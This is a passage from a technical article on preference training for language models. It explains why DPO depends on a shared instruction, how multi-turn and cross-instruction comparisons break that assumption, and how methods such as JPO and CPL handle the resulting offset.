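# Learning from Human Preferences over Whole Dialogues, without a Fixed Instruction

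## How preference training normally fixes the instruction

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. Developers use it to make the model write text that people like better. A person, or now often another AI model, compares two outputs and marks one as better. An algorithm then makes outputs of the preferred kind more probable. The best-known family of such methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In most of this work, the two outputs answer the same user message. In a smaller body of work, researchers instead compare answers to two different messages, or two whole conversations that start the same way and then diverge.

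Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Can you plan three days of sightseeing for me? I like food markets and old buildings," without saying where they are going. The assistant could ask, "Which city will you be in?" or it could assume Rome and plan three full days there. If the conversation continues, the user who got the question may answer, "Lisbon, with my mother, who can't manage stairs." The user who got the Rome plan has to correct the city to Lisbon, and may never mention the stairs.

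The user's message here is the instruction, *x*, which many papers call the prompt. Later in a dialogue, the instruction is all the text so far, since the assistant's next turn answers all of it. Each reply is a response, *y*. The model in training is the policy, π. It gives every possible response a probability π(*y* | *x*), the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and the training penalises the policy for drifting from it. A pairwise label records an instruction, the response that won the comparison (*y_w*) and the response that lost (*y_l*).

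Such labels are noisy. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the company's hired labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A usable method therefore has to treat each label as a random outcome.

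### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to do that comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. Their model gives each item a hidden score, here called its reward *r*, and makes the chance of preferring one item depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

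Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The formula can fit real labels well. Anthropic's researchers found that score gaps from a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted crowdworkers' choices at very nearly the rates the formula gives. When they added comparisons about harmfulness, the predictions became slightly under-confident.

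The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. The added number could even differ between instructions, because both responses in a pair would still receive the same addition. Labels on the sightseeing request can therefore show how much better asking is than guessing, but not whether a good answer to that request is worth more than a good answer to a question about tax.

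### Two ways of using the labels

The older route has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads an instruction and a response and gives out one number. They choose its parameters φ so that winners score above losers, by minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Reinforcement learning follows. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well, subject to a charge for leaving the reference model:

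$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without this penalty, the policy tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this recipe to GPT-2 for continuing stories in a given style and for summarising. Human labelers saw one input and four candidate outputs and picked the best. The InstructGPT team had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt and used every pair in the ranking. They described the reinforcement-learning stage as a "bandit environment", in which the system draws a prompt, takes one response, gives a reward and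 ends the episode, so the policy never receives a user's reply to something it has just written.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward function, the policy that solves the penalised problem above has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

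In words: take the reference model's probabilities, scale each one up or down according to the reward, and divide by Z(*x*) so that the results sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(*x*) cheaply, because the sum runs over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead, which gives a log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus an offset term, β log Z(*x*), that depends on the instruction alone. For two responses to one instruction the offset then drops out in three lines:

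$$
\begin{aligned}
r(x,y_w) &= \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\\
r(x,y_l) &= \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\\
r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) &= \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}
\end{aligned}
$$

In a toy version of the sightseeing request, only two replies are possible and β equals 1. The reference model asks for the city with probability 0.2 and guesses Rome with probability 0.8, and the rewards are 2 for asking and 0 for guessing. Then Z(*x*) is about 2.28, and the best policy asks with probability 0.65. The two log-ratios are 1.18 and −0.82, each lower than its reward by log Z(*x*), which is 0.82. Their difference is exactly 2, the same as the difference in rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model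 depends only on this difference.

Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the unknown best one, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Every quantity in the expression is a probability that one of the two models can compute directly. Each training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. Training needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses sampled from the policy, which largely explains the method's popularity. However, the same *x* must appear in all four probabilities. If the two responses answered different instructions, their offsets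 would differ and would not cancel.

### Fitting dialogues into the mould

Real conversations have many turns, but the formulas take only one instruction and one response. The common solution is last-turn training. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers take a dialogue of user messages and assistant replies, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, ..., *x_H*, *y_H*, and treat everything before the final reply as one long instruction. They compare and train only *y_H*. Say the assistant has guessed Rome and the user has corrected it. The instruction now consists of the original request, the whole Rome plan and the correction, and the labeler compares two possible replies. This trains how the model recovers from the wrong guess, but not the guess itself, which is now part of the instruction.

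In Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (Anthropic HH), the two replies in every comparison share an identical history. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each of its turns, and chose one. They chose the more helpful reply in conversations about helpfulness and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. The dialogue always continued from the chosen reply, so the data don't show where the other would have led. For reinforcement learning, the researchers extracted the prompts from these comparisons and had the policy write a single response to each.

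Rafailov and colleagues used the same dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of responses, and Gao and colleagues cite their work as an example of last-turn training. The DPO paper's dialogue results come only from test examples with one exchange between human and assistant, so they aren't evidence of how DPO performs over a long conversation. GPT-4, another language model, judged the responses.

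A typical preference pair comes from *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), a paper on booking assistants. The user has found an expensive hotel in the east of Cambridge and asks whether it has free Wi-Fi. Both replies correctly say that it does, but the preferred one also offers to book a room. Such an offer is useful only if the user accepts it, and the comparison ends before the user can respond.

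Common tools also build in this convention. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and software, maintains a widely used training library called TRL. Its *TRL documentation* defines a preference dataset as one for choosing between completions "to the same prompt". When a dataset does not list the prompt separately, a function described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* recovers it by taking the longest opening text that the chosen and rejected versions share.

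Recent model builders still work this way. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used an AI judge rather than people to score several candidate responses to each prompt, then paired the highest scorer with the lowest for DPO. For helpfulness data, it kept a pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2, and it discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. *Olmo 3* (2025) added synthetic multi-turn conversations to its DPO data because users commonly need a model to handle several turns. Adding turns does not necessarily mean comparing whole dialogues, however, since two examples in a pair can share a very long history and differ only in the last reply.

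Researchers who want to replace last-turn training tend to describe it as the norm. *MTSA* (2025), on safety in multi-turn conversations, says that training for many multi-round tasks uses only the last round, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) calls training on fixed conversation logs "Static Context RL". Both object that the histories in the logs differ from those the trained model will create in use. Neither paper counts how many developers train this way.

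The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes one current system in more detail. To improve Beam's open-ended conversation, Reflection cut each conversation in its prompt collection down to the first user turn and attached a fixed "anchor" response written by another model. During reinforcement learning, a judge model compared Beam's answer with the anchor on nine attributes, such as coverage, focus and tone, and returned one of five grades. Human preferences affected training indirectly. Five annotators compared each pair of model responses, and Reflection used their labels to calibrate the judge.

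That was one of many training environments. In another, Beam received stored multi-turn histories and wrote only the final turn, which is last-turn training in the strict sense. In a third set of tasks, it used tools on behalf of a simulated user who held back information until asked. As a side effect of these tasks, Beam began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversation, so the developers added graders to the first-turn environment that penalised, among other things, clarifying instead of answering. For the sightseeing request, such a grader has to judge from the opening message alone whether asking for the city is necessary.

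### Comparisons without a common starting point

The best-known early version of preference training did not use a fixed instruction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Human contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. The researchers added up the predicted rewards over each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry model to the two sums. The paper acknowledges that the clips "generally begin from different states", which made the human judgements harder to interpret, but reports that the method still worked. Raters could also declare two clips impossible to compare, and those pairs were not used to train the reward model.

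The idea of a common starting point already existed in the field by then. Christiano and colleagues contrast their set-up with a 2012 study by Wilson and others, which assumed that the system could be reset to any chosen state. That is a strong assumption for a robot or a game. For a language model, as Gao and colleagues point out, it is trivially true, because feeding in the same partial conversation restarts the model from the same place. When Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 method to text, they asked for the best response "to a given input", and they note that showing four options at once means the labeler has to read the input only once. In those papers the shared instruction looks like a convenience that was easy to arrange with text, whereas the algebra of DPO, four years later, depends on it.

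Three cases cover the comparisons that researchers now make.

| Case | What the two compared items share | Sightseeing example |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Everything up to the response | The question "Which city will you be in?" against the Rome plan |
| Shared opening | The first user message; later user messages diverge | A dialogue in which the assistant asks, learns about Lisbon and the stairs, and then plans, against one in which it guesses Rome and has to start over |
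| Nothing shared | No part of the conversation | A good answer to the sightseeing request against a poor answer to a question about tax |

Last-turn training belongs to the same-instruction case however long the history is. When two dialogues share an opening, the assistant's first replies answer the same instruction, but from its second reply onwards the histories differ because the user has been responding to different things. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding distinction between static settings, where the history is given in advance, and interactive ones, where the next user message depends on what the model has just written. Hugging Face's rule for recovering a prompt shows how poorly the standard format fits the two other cases. For a pair of dialogues with a shared opening, the rule would take the first user message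 as the prompt and everything afterwards as the model's completion, including the words the user wrote. It would find no prompt if the dialogues had nothing in common.

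## Why judge a whole dialogue instead of one response

Comparing two replies to the same message is simple, and the algebra of DPO depends on it. Researchers have given two reasons to judge whole dialogues instead. First, some effects of a reply become visible only later in the conversation. Second, a model in use has to continue conversations that contain its own earlier replies, and these may look quite different from its training data. The first reason is stronger, because developers can deal with unfamiliar conversations in other ways.

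### Effects that appear later in the dialogue

Users normally want a chatbot to answer directly, but when it lacks the information for a good answer, asking for details may be better. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater who sees only the clarifying question and the direct answer can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on how the user reacts to the question and how the chatbot then responds. They also give the example of a seller who asks too high a price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale. They therefore ask for one preference between two finished conversations that started from the same context.

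Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for the worth of a move whose effects come later, the Q-value. If *s_h* is the history before the assistant's turn *h* and *y_h* is its reply, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big(\text{reward of the finished dialogue} \mid s_h,\, y_h,\ \text{then } \pi \text{ to the end}\big)$$

The average covers everything the user might write next and every later reply the policy π might give. The value of a reply therefore depends on how well the model follows it up.

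Suppose finished sightseeing dialogues are scored out of 10. Guessing Rome leads to a 9 for the one user in ten who is going there and a 5 for the others, who have to correct the plan, so it averages 5.4. Asking for the city leads to a 9 if the assistant uses the answer properly and a 4 if it ignores the part of the answer about the stairs. Asking is then the better reply only if the assistant uses the answer properly more than 28% of the time. Raters who see only the two opening replies have to guess how often that happens, but those who see the finished dialogues don't. However, the label then depends on how well the model that finished the dialogues used the answer, so it may be wrong for a later model that uses answers better.

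This argument comes from examples rather than a test on raters. How much it matters also depends on how often later messages build on earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify user messages in real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. In multi-turn conversations, 36.4% of user messages were largely self-contained, and many others needed only the user's own earlier messages as context. When the next message is self-contained, judging the current reply by itself probably loses little.

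### Histories that the model has written itself

In last-turn training, the history comes from stored conversations in which a different or earlier model usually wrote the assistant's replies. Once the trained model is in use, the history contains its own replies instead. Gao and colleagues call this difference covariate shift. Because of it, a model can have a low training error and still do badly in conversation.

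*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small logical error in its first turn, and the student objects or gets confused. A model trained only on flawless tutoring conversations has had no practice at recovering from this, and may well make further errors.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 limits how much difference this can make. Let π_data be the policy that wrote the stored conversations and π the policy after training. A dialogue has *H* assistant turns, numbered from 0, and each turn earns a reward no larger than *R*_max in size. *J* is the expected total reward. At turn *i*, ε_i measures how far apart the two policies are on the stored histories:

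$$\varepsilon_i = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \text{data}} \sum_y \big|\pi(y\mid h) - \pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid h)\big|$$

The theorem is then

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The proof uses a second quantity, Δ_t, which measures in the same way how far apart the two policies' histories are by turn *t*. Both policies face the same opening messages, so Δ₀ is zero. Each turn adds at most ε_t, because users react to the same text in the same way and so their replies cannot widen the gap. The expected rewards at turn *t* therefore differ by at most *R*_max(Δ_t + ε_t), and summing these bounds over all turns gives the theorem. The weight (*H* − *i*) appears because a difference between the policies at turn *i* can affect the reward for that turn and every later one.

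For ten turns with ε = 0.02 at each, the weights run from 10 down to 1 and sum to 55, so the bound is 55 × 0.02 *R*_max = 1.1 *R*_max. For *H* turns with a constant ε, the weights sum to *H*(*H* + 1)/2, which is why the paper says that errors compound quadratically.

That growth requires a reward at every turn. In its own experiments, the paper gives a single reward at the end, for the final answer or document. All the earlier rewards are then zero, and the same reasoning leaves only the last turn's term:

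$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \;\le\; R_{\max}\,(\Delta_{H-1} + \varepsilon_{H-1}) \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \varepsilon_i$$

In the example, this bound is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 *R*_max, and it grows only linearly with the number of turns. It is also the relevant bound for whole-dialogue preferences, which consist of a single verdict at the end.

However, the two results are on different scales, because ten rewards can add up to 10 *R*_max and a single reward can't exceed *R*_max. As a share of the largest possible total, the bounds are 11% and 20%, and both grow linearly. The quadratic growth mostly reflects the larger total possible in a longer dialogue.

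Both are also only upper limits, so the actual difference may be much smaller. It may not even be a loss, since preference training is meant to make the model behave differently from the one in the logs. The paper proves a bound of the same form for errors in a simulated user.

### Accuracy when instructions arrive in pieces

Papers on this subject often cite *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models do go wrong in multi-turn conversations in practice. The paper split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it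 will be before Jay is ready. A model that answers before the user has mentioned melting will probably say three hours instead of the correct five.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the full instruction and revealed at most one piece of it per message. Automatic checks marked most of the answers, and a language model graded the summaries. The experiment used no preference labels. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

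Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper's headline figure, a 39% drop, is relative to each model's single-message score and averaged over all six tasks. Models kept 95.1% of their original scores when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording did not cause the drop. According to the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), a model could try again after each new piece and only its best attempt counted, so the scoring was not harsh.

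The drop in performance came mostly from lower reliability. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good and bad runs, using the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores. The good runs were only 16% worse than with a full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their first attempts.

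Later models have improved unevenly. The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the pieces in a more logical order and used only the four tasks with clear right answers. Again with a simulated user, GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

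The most recent retest is by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They adapted 414 of the tasks, sent the pieces as prepared user messages and scored only the final reply. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. Half of the eight have 27 billion parameters or fewer, but the larger commercial systems also lost a lot of accuracy outside code:

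| Accuracy, full instruction → pieces | Code | Arithmetic | Tool calls | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 87% → 41% | 94% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 98% → 38% | 99% → 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 95% → 51% | 94% → 42% |

The problem has almost disappeared on code for two of these models, so it is not inherent in conversation. On the database task, seven of the eight models, both weak and strong, scored between 36% and 43%, so something about the task itself may be limiting their scores.

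### Whether the model's own replies are to blame

A drop in accuracy could have causes other than the model's earlier replies. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of those replies directly by replaying finished conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It ran each conversation with the same user messages, once with the model's earlier replies and once without them. Deleting the replies raised accuracy from 60.2% to 78.0% on arithmetic and from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls. Accuracy on databases and code rose by only about five points, and the gain on code could be due to chance.

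Huang and colleagues show how this happens in a real conversation. A user received code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map, and later asked to use t-SNE instead. When the conversation included its earlier reply, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but without that reply it wrote correct code.

So a model's own earlier text can hurt it. History mismatch is the narrower claim that this text does harm because it differs from the histories in training. A model might copy its old mistakes even in conversations like those it was trained on. Chen, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with the user's words. When a user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell by another 8.1 points in conversation, but it also fell by 7.5 points when everything was in one message. Outdated text seems to mislead models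 whether it appears in an earlier turn or in the same message.

Liu and colleagues instead blame users' brief messages, which leave several readings open, and the simulated users' failure to correct wrong guesses. They consider early guesses a rational strategy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies, and they conclude that better training alone cannot close the gap. Their point about early guesses supports the delayed-effects argument, since a rater who sees only one reply may well reward the guess. Their conclusion about training is less convincing for this benchmark. The users' messages do contain the necessary information, because the models in Laban and colleagues' test did almost as well when they got the same pieces in a single list. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also closed most of the gap by training models of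 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate, in conversation, their own behaviour on complete instructions. The models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

### What a fixed history keeps constant

When two replies follow the same history, any difference in quality between them comes from the replies. But two whole dialogues can differ in many places. One user may have shared more information, or the assistant may have asked a good question and then written a poor plan. A single label on the whole dialogue gives the training algorithm no information about which turn made it better or worse.

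This noise can be large. Suppose that asking for the city improves the dialogue's score by one point on average, while chance events later in the conversation add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of two points to each score. Even a rater who scores every dialogue perfectly will then prefer the one with the better first reply only about 64% of the time. Developers would need many such labels to learn what they might have learned from one careful comparison of the replies, provided the rater could judge the replies correctly.

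Gao and colleagues keep the history fixed and still count delayed effects. Their current model talks with a simulated user, played by Llama-3.1-70B, up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two different replies to that history and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the two complete dialogues. On average, the difference between the scores equals the difference between the Q-values of the two replies. Because the replies share a history, the offset term cancels and nothing before the split adds noise, though chance events after it still do.

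Fixing history mismatch alone doesn't require judging whole dialogues. Developers could have the current model write the histories and ask people to compare two replies to each one. The data would then be on-policy, meaning it comes from the model being trained, but each label would still cover only a single turn.

Zheng and colleagues' training method shows that targets for single turns can work on such data without a verdict on the whole dialogue, although the method uses no preferences. The model answers instructions that arrive in pieces. At middle turns, training moves its reply towards what a slowly updated copy of the model would write if the earlier replies were missing. The target for the final answer comes from a copy that sees the complete instruction. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the user, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on instructions in pieces rose from 52.8%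 to 66.1%, while its accuracy on complete instructions hardly changed. Without the targets for the middle turns, the average was 4.5 points lower.

It needed a complete version of each instruction to learn from, and all its test tasks had answers that a program could check. The sightseeing request has neither. The user may not think of the stairs until the assistant asks a question, and whether asking was worth the delay depends on the plan that follows.

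## Comparing responses to different instructions

The simplest way to drop the shared instruction is to compare two single responses with no preceding text in common. Any method that trains on such pairs has to deal with the offset term, which no longer cancels.

### The offset that does not cancel

Suppose annotators compare response *y* to instruction *x* with response *y′* to instruction *x′*, and the Bradley-Terry model holds for rewards on one common scale. Writing each reward as a log-ratio plus its offset, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

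$$P\big((x,y) \succ (x',y')\big) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x')} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')\right)$$

The last two terms now stay in the formula. Each term has the form β log Z(*x*), which is the highest value that reward minus the KL penalty can reach on instruction *x*. Their difference is how much better an assistant can do on one instruction than on the other.

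A small example shows what happens if a developer leaves them out. Instructions A and B each have two possible responses, β equals 1, and the reference model picks each response half the time.

| Response | Reward | Best policy's probability | Log-ratio to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 4 | 0.73 | +0.38 |
| A, worse | 3 | 0.27 | −0.62 |
| B, better | 1 | 0.73 | +0.38 |
| B, worse | 0 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

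The best policy treats A and B identically because it depends only on the reward gap within each instruction, which is one point for both. But annotators prefer A's worse response to B's better one with probability σ(2) = 0.88, because its reward is two points higher. The difference between the two log-ratios is −0.62 − 0.38 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.27. Adding the offsets, 3.62 for A and 0.62 for B, raises this difference by 3 to the correct value of 2.

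If the developer applies the DPO loss to this pair anyway, starting from the best policy, training will mostly raise the probability of A's worse response and lower that of B's better one, and both changes make the policy worse. Labelling all four pairings of A with B would not fix this. Nearly all the labels favour A, so the loss would fall if both of A's log-ratios rose, but they cannot both rise because the probabilities of A's two responses must sum to one. Training would instead move those probabilities towards 50:50, which weakens the policy's preference for A's better response.

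A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, since it scores each instruction-response pair directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that labels comparing responses to the same prompt leave each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant. Labels comparing responses across instructions can also help determine these constants.

However, the best policy doesn't depend on the constants. Adding 3 to both of B's rewards wouldn't change the probabilities of B's responses. For training an assistant, labels across instructions are useful only if they also show which of two responses to the *same* instruction is better. They can show this indirectly. One of A's responses beats B's better response 95% of the time and the other beats it 88% of the time, so the first must be better than the second. Labels across instructions can also be the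 only ones available, if a dataset has one response per instruction.

### Adding the probability of the instruction

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, proposed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which trains on preferences between two instruction-response pairs. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including the user's message. JPO uses the probability of the instruction and the response together:

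$$L_{\mathrm{JPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)$$

Since π(*x*, *y*) = π(*x*) π(*y* | *x*), the quantity inside σ is the sum of a response part and an instruction part:

$$\underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_l)}}_{\text{responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}}_{\text{instructions}}$$

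When the two instructions are the same, the instruction part is zero and the loss becomes the DPO loss. When they differ, Bansal and colleagues describe the instruction part as a correction factor. To see what it corrects, consider a model that may choose its own instruction as well as its response:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\big)$$

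The solution has the same form as before, but with a single constant *Z* for all instructions, so the constant cancels in every comparison:

$$\pi^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z(x)}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms of the second formula shows that the instruction part equals β log Z(*x_w*) − β log Z(*x_l*), the missing difference between the offsets. If the reference model in the example writes A and B equally often, this best policy writes A 95% of the time and B 5%. Its log-ratios for the two instructions are 0.64 and −2.36, which differ by 3. Adding 3 to the −1 from the responses gives 2, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.88.

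An assistant can't choose which instruction it gets, because users write the instructions. The probabilities the model assigns to instructions only absorb the offsets during training, and developers can ignore them afterwards. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this does no harm, because the probabilities of responses given the instructions are the same as in the ordinary problem. In practice, one network computes the probabilities of both instructions and responses, and training can lower the loss by changing either. A Reddit post is much longer than its summary, so small changes in the probability of each word of the post could account for a label that should have changed how the model writes summaries.

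### Judging by regret

Another way to handle the offset is to assume that it never affected people's preferences. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge behaviour by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available choice. In the example, A's worse response has a regret of 1, since a response worth 4 was available. B's better response has a lower reward but a regret of 0, so people who judge by regret should usually prefer it.

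The idea comes from work on agents that act over many steps. Suppose a robot receives a reward only on reaching a goal, and people compare two short clips in which it doesn't get there. The summed reward is zero in both, so a model based on summed reward predicts indifference, even if the robot moved towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other. A model based on regret predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the robot moved towards the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which proposed the regret model, reports that regret predicted real human preferences better than summed reward did.

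To turn regret into a training loss, Hejna and colleagues use the advantage, *A**, which is the value of a choice minus the value of behaving optimally from that point. With a penalty for departing from a reference model, in the form given by *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), the advantage for a single response is

$$A^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

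Subtracting the offset leaves the log-ratio that DPO uses. The probability that A's worse response beats B's better one is then σ(−0.62 − 0.38) = 0.27. Measuring regret against the best response instead of the best penalised policy gives the same probability here, because the two measures shift A and B by the same amount.

The original method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), compares segments of behaviour that may start anywhere. At step *t* the agent is in state *s_t* and takes action *a_t*. A discount γ gives later steps less weight, and α plays the role of β. Without a reference model, the loss is

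$$L_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_{\text{preferred}}\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{\text{rejected}}\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

No unknown constant remains because a policy's probabilities must sum to one in every state, and adding a nonzero constant to every log-probability in a state would change that sum. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, the loss recovers the optimal policy. In their simulated robot manipulation experiments, CPL matched earlier reinforcement-learning methods while running 1.6 times as fast, but these experiments are not evidence about how people compare text.

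For single responses, CPL with a reference model is the DPO loss applied to two different instructions. This loss trained the policy in the wrong direction under the reward assumption but is correct under the regret assumption, so whether it is the right loss depends on how people make these judgements. The regret assumption also demands a lot of annotators, because to judge how far an answer to a tax question falls short, they need a fair idea of the best answer the assistant could have given.

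JPO can fit labels that follow either reward or regret. The instruction part settles at the difference between the offsets if the labels follow reward, and at zero if they follow regret.

### Methods that need no pairs on one instruction

Developers can also avoid asking for comparisons across instructions. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. If ρ is the log-ratio log π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*), KTO gives each response the value

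$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

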